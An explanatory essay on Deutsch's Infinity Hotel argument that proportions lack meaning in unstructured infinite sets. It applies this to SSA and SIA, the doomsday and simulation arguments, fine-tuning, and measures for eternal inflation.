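# Deutsch's Infinity Hotel argument against anthropic probability reasoning

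## Anthropic arguments and the proportions they rely on

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that we exist as observers of a certain kind, in a certain place and time. Cosmologists use it to explain why the constants of physics suit life. Philosophers have used it to estimate how long humanity will last and how likely it is that we live in a computer simulation. In chapter 8 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch uses an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms to argue that proportions and probabilities have no meaning in an infinite set with no further structure, and that anthropic reasoning alone therefore cannot make predictions. He criticizes the anthropic explanation of the constants in that chapter, but does not discuss the argument about humanity's future. Whether his objection applies to a given argument depends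 on whether that argument needs a proportion, and at which step.

### From fishing nets to random observers

If you catch a hundred fish longer than six inches with a net that cannot hold anything smaller, you have learned nothing about whether the pond contains small fish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He also cites the magazine *Literary Digest*, which forecast that Alf Landon would win the American presidential election of 1936. The magazine took its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, so it missed many of the poorer voters who gave Franklin Roosevelt his landslide. Both are examples of selection effects, in which the way someone gathers data limits what can turn up in it.

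An observation selection effect arises because nobody can gather data without existing. Observers will always find that they come from a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rare such planets are. The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth therefore fits the hypothesis that it evolves on most Earth-like planets and the hypothesis that it rarely does equally well, so long as both make it likely that intelligent life arises somewhere. Bostrom adds that a telepathic survey of every alien civilisation would not help, since all of them would report that life had evolved on their planet too. Hardly anyone disputes this kind of reasoning. It doesn't rely on proportions, because it requires only that at least one planet be inhabited.

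The stronger step applies when the world is very large. In *Anthropic Principles*, a later chapter of the same book, Bostrom considers a universe so big and so random that every possible human observation occurs somewhere, if only in a brain briefly formed by chance collisions of matter. Two theories of such a universe might differ on the temperature of the faint microwave glow left over from the early universe. On one theory it is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which is what astronomers measure, and on the other it is 3.1 degrees. Both theories imply that somebody somewhere reads 2.7 off an instrument. The bare fact that the reading occurs therefore cannot favour either theory, and astronomical observations in general seem to stop counting as evidence.

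Bostrom responds by asking what *most* observers would see. If the glow is at 2.7 degrees, nearly everyone who measures it finds that value, whereas if it is at 3.1 degrees, only a few deluded or unlucky observers find 2.7. This reasoning assumes typicality, meaning that we should expect to be like most observers in some chosen group. Bostrom's version, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), is that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the actual observers in your reference class, which is the group from which you treat yourself as drawn. The randomness describes your ignorance about which observer you are, so it doesn't require that you were actually selected at random.

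SSA looks like common sense in a simple case. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another of Bostrom's chapters, describes a dungeon of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and no prisoner can see the color of his own. Each should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, because the proportion of blue cells is all he has to go on. If they all bet on blue, ninety of them win.

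Choosing the reference class is harder. The cosmologist Ken Olum gives an example in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, being human was a hundred times likelier on heads, and SSA makes you about 99% confident of heads. If they do not, your confidence in heads stays at one half. It seems odd that the answer should depend on the mental powers of chimpanzees when you already know you are not one. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that the choice makes no difference to substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Such a class would presumably include the chimpanzees, since the coin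 determines how many of them there are. But their arguments for this claim about reference classes are intuitive, and they leave the formal theory to later work.

### Where SSA and SIA part

The main rival to using SSA alone is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. An example in Bostrom's chapter of thought experiments shows how the two differ. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it makes one room, with a black-bearded man inside. On heads it makes two rooms, one holding a black-bearded man and the other a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, you are in one of them, and you know all this.

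Before the lights come on, you assign tails a probability of 1/2 if you use SSA, because the coin was fair, and 1/3 if you use SIA, because heads makes twice as many observers. When the lights come on, you see that your beard is black, which was certain on tails and had a probability of 1/2 on heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence was under that hypothesis. The probability of tails therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under SSA, and from 1/3 to 1/2 under SIA.

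Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, puts the difference in a formula. Let n be the number of observers in a possible world who are in exactly your situation, and let r be the number of observers in that world who belong to your reference class. Then:

- SIA multiplies the prior probability of each world by n.
- SSA multiplies it by n/r.

In both cases, one then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, once you have seen your beard, n is 1 for both outcomes, while r is 1 for tails and 2 for heads. SIA therefore leaves the odds even, and SSA makes them two to one in favour of tails.

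SSA needs a proportion within each world. SIA doesn't, but it has to compare the number of people in one world with the number in another, which is also a ratio. Carlsmith, who prefers SIA, accepts that infinities cause problems for both assumptions and that the problems may be worse for SIA.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it; the philosopher John Leslie developed it in print. In Olum's version, about 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose there are only two possibilities. On S, the short future, 200 billion people will ever live. On L, the long future, 200 trillion will. Write N for the fact that your own place in the order of births is roughly the 60 billionth. Bayes' rule gives

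P(S | N) = P(N | S) P(S) / [ P(N | S) P(S) + P(N | L) P(L) ].

If you are a random member of all the humans who will ever live, the chance of having any particular place in the order is one divided by the total. That makes P(N | S) one in 200 billion and P(N | L) one in 200 trillion, which is a thousand times smaller. Dividing through by P(N | S) leaves

P(S | N) = P(S) / [ P(S) + 0.001 × P(L) ].

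Bostrom works this through in his chapter *The Doomsday Argument* with a prior probability of 5% for the short future, which rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 98%. Even a prior of one in a thousand would rise to nearly one half. Bostrom compares the inference to drawing a ball from one of two urns, one with balls numbered up to ten and the other up to a million. If you draw number 7, you should be almost certain that it came from the ten-ball urn.

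The proportion is one divided by the total number of humans. Brewer and colleagues, who keep this factor in their own calculation, describe it as the fraction of *Homo sapiens* that a single person makes up. The astrophysicist Richard Gott's version relies on a proportion even more explicitly. He assumes a 95% chance that we fall within the middle 95% of all human births. With 60 billion births so far, that implies between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion still to come. Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it ignores what we already know about the risks.

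SIA undoes the update. Before considering your place in the order, you multiply each prior by the number of people who would ever exist. Bostrom's prior puts the odds of S to L at 5 to 95. The long future holds a thousand times as many people, so SIA moves the odds to 5 to 95,000, and the probability of the short future drops to about 0.005%. Your place in the order is a thousand times more likely under S, so taking it into account returns the odds to 5 to 95. Olum shows this in general: the total number of people appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves only the prior.

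The two camps disagree about whether one should make that first move. Olum imagines an experimenter who tosses a fair coin, draws people at random from a large pool of volunteers, ten if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. If you are among those drawn, that favours tails by a hundred to one, and learning that your room is one of the first ten brings you back to even odds. But if she had promised you a place however the coin landed, your being there would be no evidence about the coin, and a low room number would leave you 99% confident of heads. Olum holds that coming into existence resembles the random draw, since nobody was promised a place. That seems right as far as it goes.

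However, if two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well but one has a trillion times as many observers, SIA makes that theory a trillion times more likely than the other before anyone does an experiment. Bostrom thinks this is absurd and rejects SIA, although he too finds the doomsday argument inconclusive. Olum accepts the consequence if the two theories start with equal priors, but suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior the larger the universe it posits.

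### The anthropic account of fine-tuning

Physicists call the universe fine-tuned for life because slightly different values of certain constants would apparently have ruled out life as we know it. Bostrom's primer sets out one explanation, which is that there are many universes, or many distant regions, in which the constants take different values. Nearly all of them may be barren, but observers can find themselves only where the constants allow observers, so we should not be surprised that ours do.

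Stated this way, the account resembles the reasoning about life on Earth. It requires that many universes actually exist and that at least one of them permits life, but it doesn't use a proportion. However, a brain can form by chance even in a universe hostile to life, and if there are enough such universes, or large enough ones, some of these stray observers will exist. Observers would then not be confined to universes whose constants suit life. In *Anthropic Principles* Bostrom repairs the account by relying on the *vast majority* of observers. If nearly all of them live in fine-tuned universes, we should expect to see a fine-tuned universe. This reasoning is SSA, and it requires a proportion. He notes in passing that "majority" cannot mean a plain count here, because the stray observers may be just as numerous as the ordinary ones when both groups are infinite. He then sets infinite populations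 aside and continues with finite numbers.

Any numerical prediction also requires a proportion. To say which value of a constant we should expect to measure, a cosmologist has to know what share of observers measure each value, which depends on how often each kind of universe occurs.

### The simulation argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and asks how many minds like ours would then be simulated. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on designs already known in outline, could perform about 10^42 operations a second, so it could run this simulation in one second with a millionth of its power.

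Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to reach such technology, q the fraction of those that take an interest in simulating their ancestors, and m the average number of such simulations that each interested civilisation runs. Each simulation holds about as many people as one original history, so the size of a history cancels out, and the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

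pqm / (pqm + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches that stage, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, then pqm is 100 and the fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. Because m could be enormous, the fraction is close to 1 unless p or q is close to 0. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach the stage, almost none that reach it run these simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

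To get from this arithmetic about populations to a belief about yourself, Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing else you know bears on which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should be x. He insists that this is a weaker assumption than the one behind the doomsday argument, where you reason as if you were a random member of all humans past and future, even though you know what century it is. The two assumptions do differ, but only in what they let you infer from a proportion. The simulation argument still depends on proportions, since p, q and the final fraction are all shares of some population.

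### Dividing infinity by infinity

In a finite population, a proportion is one count divided by another. Ninety of the dungeon's hundred cells are blue, so the proportion of blue cells can only be 90%.

Mathematicians compare the sizes of infinite sets by pairing their members instead of counting them. Two sets are in one-to-one correspondence when some rule pairs every member of each with exactly one member of the other. For finite sets this agrees with counting. If every saucer holds one cup and no cups are left over, there are as many cups as saucers. An infinite set is countably infinite if some rule pairs its members one-to-one with the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The even numbers are countably infinite because 1 can be paired with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. So are the multiples of a million. Part of an infinite set can therefore be paired one-to-one with the whole set, which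 is impossible for a finite set.

Now suppose the universe contains countably infinitely many simulated people and countably infinitely many people who are not simulated. To find the ratio of one group to the other, we must divide infinity by infinity. Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. But two countably infinite sets combined make another countably infinite set, and so do three, or a million. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and a million are therefore equally good answers, and the division has no definite result. More information about the people would not help, because we already know how many are in each group.

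Going through the people one at a time and keeping a running tally doesn't solve this, because the resulting proportion depends on the order in which they are counted. The same is true of whole numbers. If they are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the share of even numbers settles at a half. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, the share settles at a third, even though both lists contain every whole number exactly once. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) applies this comparison directly to counts of observers.

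Cosmologists face this problem too. Many of them think that inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe, goes on forever in some places and keeps producing new regions like ours. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) describes the usual way to define the relative probability of two kinds of event there, which is to divide the number of times one happens by the number of times the other does. Both numbers are infinite, so physicists have to add a measure, a rule that gives meaning to proportions and averages in a set, including an infinite one. *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013), a defence of inflation, grants that this need arises wherever everything that can happen happens infinitely often, because even the difference between a common event and an extremely rare one then depends on comparing infinities.

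## Infinity Hotel: the argument and its premises

In chapter 8 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch uses a thought experiment about a hotel to examine the problem of dividing infinity by infinity. According to Kragh's *The True (?) Story of Hilbert's Infinite Hotel* (2014), the mathematician David Hilbert described the hotel in a lecture at Göttingen in January 1925, as a simple example of how infinite sets differ from finite ones. Hilbert's lectures weren't published until 2013, but the physicist George Gamow made the hotel known through a popular book in 1947. Philosophers took it up in the 1970s, mostly to argue about whether an actual infinity of things could exist. Deutsch accepts that infinite sets make sense, and asks what words like "typical", "rare" and "probable" mean when we apply them to such sets.

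### A hotel with no typical room

Infinity Hotel has rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and every room has one guest. When a new guest arrives, the management asks everybody to move to the next room up. There is no last room, so everybody has somewhere to go, and the newcomer takes room 1. If a train brings infinitely many newcomers, everybody moves to the room with double their number, which leaves the odd-numbered rooms free.

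Averages over the hotel's infinitely many rooms are also ambiguous. Each guest pays a dollar a night. The management uses the rents from rooms 1 to 1,000 to buy champagne and services for room 1, the rents from rooms 1,001 to 2,000 to do the same for room 2, and so on. Every guest gets several hundred dollars' worth of luxury, and the hotel still makes a profit. The income per room is one dollar if you match each dollar to the room it came from, and a thousand dollars if you match it to the room it is spent on.

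Guests prefer low room numbers because they pass their trash up the corridor, so the guest in room 1 never handles anyone else's. Getting a low number feels like winning a lottery. Yet every guest is closer to the beginning than almost all the others, because only finitely many rooms come before any given room and infinitely many come after it. No room number is therefore typical. Deutsch applies this to knowledge, which will always be near its beginning if it can grow without limit. *the most important century is not unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the point to people and argues that an infinite future would contain no typical human. Deutsch does not draw that conclusion in the chapter.

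Deutsch next examines the terms "rare" and "common". He reorders the whole numbers, as the cosmologist Alan Guth had done before him, so that only a third of them appear to be odd. Reordering can produce any other share too, because neither the odd nor the even numbers run out. For example, you could list one odd number, then 999,999 even ones, and repeat. This works only when there are infinitely many of both kinds. If only ten rooms had red doors, no reordering could make red doors common.

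### The book puzzle

Suppose you are a guest and a wrapped book arrives in your room. The management has sent Deutsch's earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, to every millionth room and *The Beginning of Infinity* to all the others. The chance that you have the earlier book seems to be one in a million.

Before you can open the parcel, the management announces that everyone must change rooms. The recipients of one book will go to odd-numbered rooms and the recipients of the other to even-numbered rooms, but the management does not say which is which. The move is possible because each book has infinitely many recipients. For example, the management could send the guests from rooms 1,000,000, 2,000,000, 3,000,000 and so on to rooms 1, 3, 5 and so on, and everyone else, in order, to rooms 2, 4, 6 and so on.

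You move, and your new number doesn't tell you which book you have. But the recipients of the older book now fill every second room, so the reasoning that first gave you a one in a million chance of having it now gives you one in two. Deutsch thinks that you should presumably be no less sure than before about which book you have, since you have learned nothing about it. He rejects the method because it contradicts itself. He also says that all other methods of assessing the chance are wrong, because in Infinity Hotel there is no such probability. Years earlier, a footnote in Olum's *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* had made the general point that choosing at random from a countably infinite set is not well defined if every item has equal weight.

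### Universes with different constants

Deutsch then replaces the rooms with infinitely many universes, which all have the same laws except that one constant, D, has a different value in each. Infinitely many of these universes produce astrophysicists and infinitely many do not. We can number the universes so that those with astrophysicists get the even numbers, but we could also number them so that only every trillionth universe has astrophysicists, or only every trillionth one lacks them. Whether D seems fine-tuned therefore depends on how we number the universes.

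Deutsch then supposes that physicists could calculate which values of D lead to astrophysicists, though he stresses that nobody can do this in reality. In his example, all but one in a trillion of the universes with D between 137 and 138 have astrophysicists, while only one in a trillion of those outside that range do. Infinitely many universes with astrophysicists lie inside the range and infinitely many lie outside it, so we can make either group look as rare as we like by renumbering them. Anthropic theorists therefore can't conclude, as they would want to, that anyone who measures D is unlikely to find a value outside the range. Deutsch adds that every universe with D between 137.4 and 137.6 has astrophysicists. Renumbering can't change that, but this fact doesn't support the prediction, because it doesn't determine what share of all astrophysicists live in that band.

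Ordering the universes by their value of D does not solve the problem of arbitrary numbering. If a constant can take any value in a range, there are uncountably many universes, too many to number 1, 2, 3. Deutsch mentions this and says that it only makes the problem worse, without explaining why. One reason is that the length of a range depends on which quantity we choose to write down. Suppose that a constant can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Universes with a value below 1 take up half of that range. If physicists recorded the square of the constant instead, the range would run from 0 to 4, and those universes would take up only a quarter of it. The choice between a constant and its square is as arbitrary as the choice of numbering.

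### Lyra's device

Deutsch next describes a world in which proportions do have a meaning. A girl called Lyra, born in universe 1, has a device that carries her to other universes in a fixed order. On one setting, she spends a minute in universe 2, half a minute in universe 3, a quarter of a minute in universe 4 and so on. After two minutes she has visited every universe, and the device takes her home. Her instruments keep a running average of what they find, giving every universe the same weight however briefly she was there. If the even-numbered universes have astrophysicists and the odd-numbered ones do not, her instruments show an average of 0.5 when she returns.

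A device that visited the universes in another order could give a different reading, but Deutsch supposes that the laws of physics allow only one order. In Lyra's world it is therefore meaningful to say that half the universes have astrophysicists, and anthropic reasoning can make testable predictions. This is because the universes form a single physical system rather than just a set, and the system's internal connections provide a measure.

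The hotel comes close to meeting this standard. Its guests pass their trash to the next room within a minute, then within half a minute, then a quarter, so a bag from room 1 goes past every room in two minutes. An instrument in the bag could keep a running average, just as Lyra's does. But a measure requires laws that favour one order over the rest, and Deutsch could reply that the hotel's laws do not favour this one, because the management can also send people from any room to the one with double its number, or shuffle them in countless other ways.

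A unique order alone does not determine the instruments' final reading. If Lyra's instruments weighted each universe by the time she spent there, the same journey would give two thirds instead of a half, because the even-numbered universes take up 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3 of the two minutes. Deutsch avoids this by specifying instruments that ignore time. The running average must also converge. If universes with and without astrophysicists alternated in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average would swing between about a third and two thirds forever, and the order would not determine any final reading.

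### Smolin's evolving universes

Just before he introduces Lyra, Deutsch criticizes the physicist Lee Smolin's theory that black holes give rise to new universes. As Deutsch tells it, the laws of a new universe depend on conditions in its parent, and intelligent beings could influence black holes to produce more universes friendly to people. He asks how many universes there were initially. If there were infinitely many, the problem of counting them remains, and universes with astrophysicists need not make up a larger share of the total just because they have more offspring. If the collection has always existed, it must have reached equilibrium infinitely long ago, as the cosmologist Frank Tipler pointed out, so the evolution the theory relies on never happened. If there were only finitely many, we still need to know why the laws of the whole system allow astrophysicists to arise.

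Smolin's own version, in *The fate of black hole singularities* (1994), does not rely on the part about intelligent beings, which he attributes to Crane. He assumes that the constants change by small random amounts each time a black hole produces a universe. Universes that make many black holes leave many descendants, which inherit nearly the same constants. After enough generations, a universe picked at random from all the descendants almost certainly has constants close to a local peak in the number of black holes, whatever constants the first universe had. The theory therefore predicts that almost any small change to our constants would not increase the number of black holes. Smolin explains in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* that the changes between generations have to be small, because large ones would scatter universes at random over the possible values.

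Smolin considers it very unlikely that a universe makes infinitely many black holes. If he is right, each generation is finite, and "picked at random" has its ordinary meaning. Deutsch's objection about infinite starting populations therefore doesn't apply to this version. If the generations continue forever, the total becomes infinite, but the universes can still be sorted by parentage into finite groups. Deutsch credits Smolin with proposing physical connections between universes but says parent-offspring links are not enough, which seems too quick. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin contrasts such family trees with eternal inflation, where universes form in a single step and mostly never affect one another.

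His objection about the laws of the whole system is stronger. Smolin has to assume that the changes are small and random, and he admitted in the later paper that no one had checked this in a detailed study. Still, it is odd for Deutsch to call the theory a variant of the anthropic explanation. Smolin offered it as an alternative, and in 1994 he made a complaint close to Deutsch's own, that the anthropic principle has no predictive power because nothing defines the collection of universes it refers to.

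### The five premises

Deutsch does not number his premises, but the argument uses five:

1. Anthropic predictions need proportions, such as the share of observers who measure a given value of D.
2. The set of universes or observers is infinite, and it has infinitely many members of each kind that the prediction compares.
3. In an infinite set with no further structure, proportions depend on how we label the members.
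4. No scientific explanation can depend on how we label the things it describes.
5. The theories that people have proposed to explain fine-tuning anthropically supply no measure that would pick out one proportion as the right one.

It follows that "anthropic reasoning, by itself, cannot make predictions". The words "by itself" matter because Deutsch has no objection to anthropic predictions once physics supplies a measure, as the Lyra story shows.

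The first premise does not cover all anthropic reasoning, since we can explain why we find ourselves on a habitable planet without using a proportion. The second premise limits the argument to infinite sets, so the argument does not apply to a theory with a very large but finite number of universes. Hilbert himself would have rejected this premise for the real world. Kragh quotes him as saying that infinity "is nowhere to be found in reality".

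The third premise is mathematical, and reordering the whole numbers proves it for countable sets. Some comparisons are still meaningful. Finitely many exceptions in an infinite set are negligible in any order, and Deutsch himself says that "almost all" mathematical functions cannot be computed, because only countably many of the uncountably many functions are computable. He treats the fourth premise as obvious, and it is hard to deny as long as a label is only a name. But the order in which universes form, or their distance from one another, may be a physical fact, so a cosmologist who counts by either can say that it is not a label. Deutsch would then ask whether the laws of physics make that order the only relevant one.

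The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, a claim about particular theories. Deutsch supports it in two sentences, saying that none of the anthropic theories provides a measure and that most are little more than speculation about universes with other constants. He says quantum theory does supply a measure, but all its universes have the same constants. Cosmologists have proposed measures for eternal inflation, so the premise has to be checked against each one.

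### Chance and proportion

A guest might answer the book puzzle by sticking to one in a million throughout, because the move told her nothing about her parcel. This is a good reason not to switch to one in two, but it doesn't explain where one in a million came from.

That depends on what she knows. If she is in room 7 and knows that the management started counting at room 1, she can be certain that she has the newer book. If she knows her room number but not where the count began, there are a million possible starting points, and she can treat them as equally likely. This gives a probability of one in a million without relying on an infinite set, and it does not depend on how the management later arranges the guests. Deutsch's claim that all methods are wrong overlooks this case. His puzzle works only for a guest who has no idea which room she was in. She can rely only on the share of rooms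 that received each book, which depends on the order of the rooms. A guest who first hears about the books after the move would reason in the same way about the same parcels and arrive at one in two, and neither guest can show that her order is the right one.

Now suppose that the management rolls a million-sided die for each guest and sends the older book only if the die lands on 1. With probability 1, infinitely many guests get each book, so the two groups of recipients are just as large as before. But the die makes your chance of having the older book one in a million, and moving you to another room doesn't change how it landed. If you knew how the management matched guests to rooms, your new room number might be evidence about which book you have, and you would apply Bayes' rule with one in a million as the prior. So there can be definite probabilities in an infinite population, provided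 that something other than counting its members supplies them.

As far as anyone knows, nothing like this die decided which observers we would be. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, call it a "selection fallacy" to assume without evidence that a physical process chose us at random from some class of objects. Bostrom's SSA assumes no such process, but it then has to derive probabilities from the proportions of different observers. Prisoners in his dungeon can work these out by counting its hundred cells, but no count would determine the proportions in Infinity Hotel.

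A cosmological theory might introduce chance earlier, by assigning each new universe its constants at random with known odds. Relabelling the universes would not change those odds. But to predict what a typical observer measures, a cosmologist would also need to know how many observers each kind of universe contains. If a single universe can contain infinitely many, the counting problem arises again.

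## Measures: ways to define proportions in an infinite set

A running tally depends on the order of counting. There is a short proof that no probability can avoid this by assigning proportions directly, regardless of the numbering.

### What relabelling rules out

Suppose that a probability on the whole numbers stays the same under every relabelling, and let A and B be any two infinite sets of whole numbers that each leave out infinitely many. A relabelling can turn A into B by sending the first member of A to the first member of B, the second to the second and so on, then doing the same with the numbers outside each set. A and B must therefore have the same probability, p.

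Now split the whole numbers into three sets:

- 1, 4, 7, 10, ...
- 2, 5, 8, 11, ...
- 3, 6, 9, 12, ...

Each of the three sets is infinite and leaves out infinitely many numbers, so each has the same probability, p. The sets don't overlap and together contain every number, so 3p = 1 and p = 1/3. But the first two sets combined are also infinite and leave out infinitely many numbers, so the combination has probability p as well. Adding the probabilities of those two sets gives 2p, so 2p = p and p = 0, which contradicts p = 1/3.

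The proof assumes only that the probabilities of two or three non-overlapping sets add up, and that sets like these have probabilities. Pruss (2020) points out in *label independence and lotteries* that it is enough to assume one such set has a probability. Anyone who wants to ignore labels completely must therefore deny that any of these sets has a probability, as Deutsch does for Infinity Hotel.

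The philosopher of science John Norton keeps the indifference to labels and gives up probability instead. Relabelling outcomes doesn't change how many a set contains or leaves out, so phrases like "all but finitely many" keep their meaning. Norton (2018), in *Eternal Inflation*, uses this to build a weaker logic in which a finite set of outcomes is "unlikely", a set that leaves out only finitely many is "likely", and a set that both contains and leaves out infinitely many is "as likely as not".

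This logic supports very few conclusions about universes. Norton considers a number that measures the density of matter and energy in a universe, which is close to 1 in ours. If infinitely many universes fall inside each range and infinitely many fall outside it, a value between 0.9 and 1.1 has the same chance as a value between 0.8 and 1.2, although the first range lies within the second. Repeated trials do not help either, because the logic gives no reason to expect frequencies to stabilize.

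*Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020) replies that Norton's negative results depend on treating chance as a thing in its own right. The reply has some merit, since the narrower range stays inside the wider one under any relabelling. We could rank the narrower range as less likely without giving either a number. But that wouldn't help us compare two infinite groups that don't overlap, such as universes with astrophysicists and universes without them.

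### What an order provides

If we accept 1, 2, 3 and so on as the right order, we can define a proportion for many sets of whole numbers. The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the first N whole numbers that belong to it. Odd numbers have density 1/2, and multiples of a million have density one in a million.

Other sets, such as the numbers that start with the digit 1, have no density. Their share is 1/9 among the numbers up to 9, rises to 11/19 at 19, falls back to 1/9 at 99, and rises to 111/199 at 199. It keeps swinging between 1/9 and roughly 5/9, so it has no limit.

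Some relabellings also leave density unchanged, but others alter it, so density is only as meaningful as the room order used to define it. If every guest in Infinity Hotel moves up one room, any group of guests still occupies the same share of the rooms. If every guest instead moves to the room with double their current number, the guests from the even-numbered rooms go from filling half the rooms to filling a quarter.

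### Equal chances in an infinite lottery

The standard axioms of probability don't allow every room to have the same chance. One of them, countable additivity, requires the probability of a countably infinite collection of non-overlapping outcomes to equal the sum of their separate probabilities, so the chances of all the rooms must add up to 1. As Norton explains in his work on infinite lotteries, equal chances above zero add up to infinity, and equal chances of zero add up to zero.

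One solution is to require only finite additivity, an idea that *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) traces to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The probabilities of disjoint sets then have to add up only when there are finitely many sets, so every room can have probability zero while the whole hotel has probability 1. Such a probability can agree with natural density wherever density exists and also cover sets that have no density. However, it can give the set of numbers starting with 1 any value from 1/9 to 5/9, and the lottery does not determine which value is right.

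Finite additivity has strange consequences too. Suppose you and a friend each draw a number from separate lotteries of this kind. Whatever number you see on your ticket, only finitely many numbers are lower, so you should be certain that your friend's is higher. Your friend, looking at the other ticket, should be equally certain that yours is higher.

A different approach gives each ticket an infinitesimal chance, which is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. This removes the awkward result that a ticket with probability zero can win. *Fair Infinite Lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) uses non-standard analysis, a branch of mathematics that makes such quantities rigorous. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2011) develops a general theory in which every set of outcomes has a probability and a different rule for infinite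 sums replaces countable additivity.

Finitely additive and infinitesimal probabilities can coherently give every room an equal chance, but neither avoids the relabelling proof, which adds the probabilities of at most three sets. If either kind of probability gives the odd-numbered rooms about a half, some relabellings must change the probabilities it assigns. Neither determines which order of rooms a guest should use.

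### Cutoffs in eternal inflation

Physics might supply the order. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, Guth gives a simple picture of how inflation produces infinitely many regions like ours, which he calls pocket universes. A patch of rapidly expanding space triples in size, and a third of it stops inflating and becomes a pocket universe. The remaining two thirds are two patches, each as large as the original. Each triples and splits in the same way, leaving four patches, then eight, without end.

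In *Inflation and Eternal Inflation* (2000), Guth had already used the reordered whole numbers to show that proportions among these universes are ambiguous. He then considers counting the universes in the order in which they form, but the theory gives no single order unless cosmologists add something to it. No signal from one pocket universe can reach the place where another forms, and in relativity, observers moving differently can disagree about which of two such formations came first. A cosmologist who hoped to answer Deutsch by treating the date of formation as a physical fact rather than a label would therefore need such an addition.

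Cosmologists therefore choose a cutoff. They define a time coordinate across all of space, count everything that happens before some time t, calculate the proportions, and let t grow. In eternal inflation, the choice of boundary continues to matter as t grows, because the population grows exponentially and a large share of it always lies near the boundary. In Guth's simple picture, more than half of the pocket universes that exist after any step formed in that step. If the population had a steady density, the choice would usually matter less as the counted region grew.

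With realistic numbers, if t is the time shown by clocks carried along with the expansion, the number of pocket universes grows by a factor of about e^(10^37) every second. Universes just old enough to contain a civilisation at our stage therefore outnumber, by that factor, those old enough to contain one that is a second more advanced. Guth calculates that we should be almost certain that no such advanced civilisation exists in our pocket universe. He calls this the youngness paradox and takes it as a sign that the cutoff is wrong.

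The philosophers Dorr and Arntzenius describe several alternatives in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2016). The scale-factor measure replaces clock time with how much space has expanded. The causal diamond measure counts only what lies within a region defined by light signals to and from a single path through spacetime. Pocket-based measures calculate proportions inside each kind of pocket, then give the kinds different weights. At least some pocket-based measures imply that nearly all observers are brains that formed by chance in cold, empty space.

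### Olum's cards

Olum (2012) asks in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* whether any measure could work, including ones not yet proposed. He proposes two axioms. The first is that your probabilities should not change if time passes and you learn nothing new, provided that nobody could have died or come into existence in the meantime. The second is that indistinguishable observers who meet should agree on the chance of anything they can all observe.

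He then imagines a machine that creates three people every hour, forever. In each group, one person has a blue card in his pocket and two have red cards, but nobody has looked. Each group shares an apartment and can talk. They know that exactly one of them has a blue card and have no way to tell themselves apart, so each must give himself a 1/3 chance of having it.

The machine later closes the bedroom doors and rearranges the rooms. It puts one of the red-card holders from hour N with the blue-card holder from hour 2N − 1, and the other with the blue-card holder from hour 2N. Everybody gets exactly one roommate, and every pair has one blue card. (Time runs more slowly in some rooms, so both members of a pair have waited half an hour by their own clocks when the doors open.) Everybody knew the plan from the start, so nobody has learned anything, and the first axiom keeps the chance of blue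 at 1/3. But the two people in each apartment know that one of them has the blue card, so the second axiom requires 1/2, and no measure can satisfy both axioms.

The trick works for the same reason as the reshuffling in Infinity Hotel, but Olum's argument is harder to dismiss as a matter of labels because both groupings are physical facts and the people in them can talk to one another.

A cutoff has to break one of the axioms. If it includes everyone whose half hour ends before a given external time, the answer shifts from 1/3 to 1/2 with no new information. If it includes everyone created before that time, the answer stays at 1/3, but some people who are included share an apartment with people who are not. Treating the cutoff as a real end of time would remove the conflict, but only by making the universe finite.

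Guth and the cosmologist Vitaly Vanchurin accept that probabilities can shift merely because time passes. Olum objects with an example. You are outside your house, ten seconds' run from either door, and exactly one door is unlocked. You are now 99% sure it is the front door, but you know that by the time you reach either door you will be 99% sure it is the back door, although nobody will have touched the locks. If a tiger appears now, you have no sensible place to run, which seems a serious drawback of keeping the cutoff.

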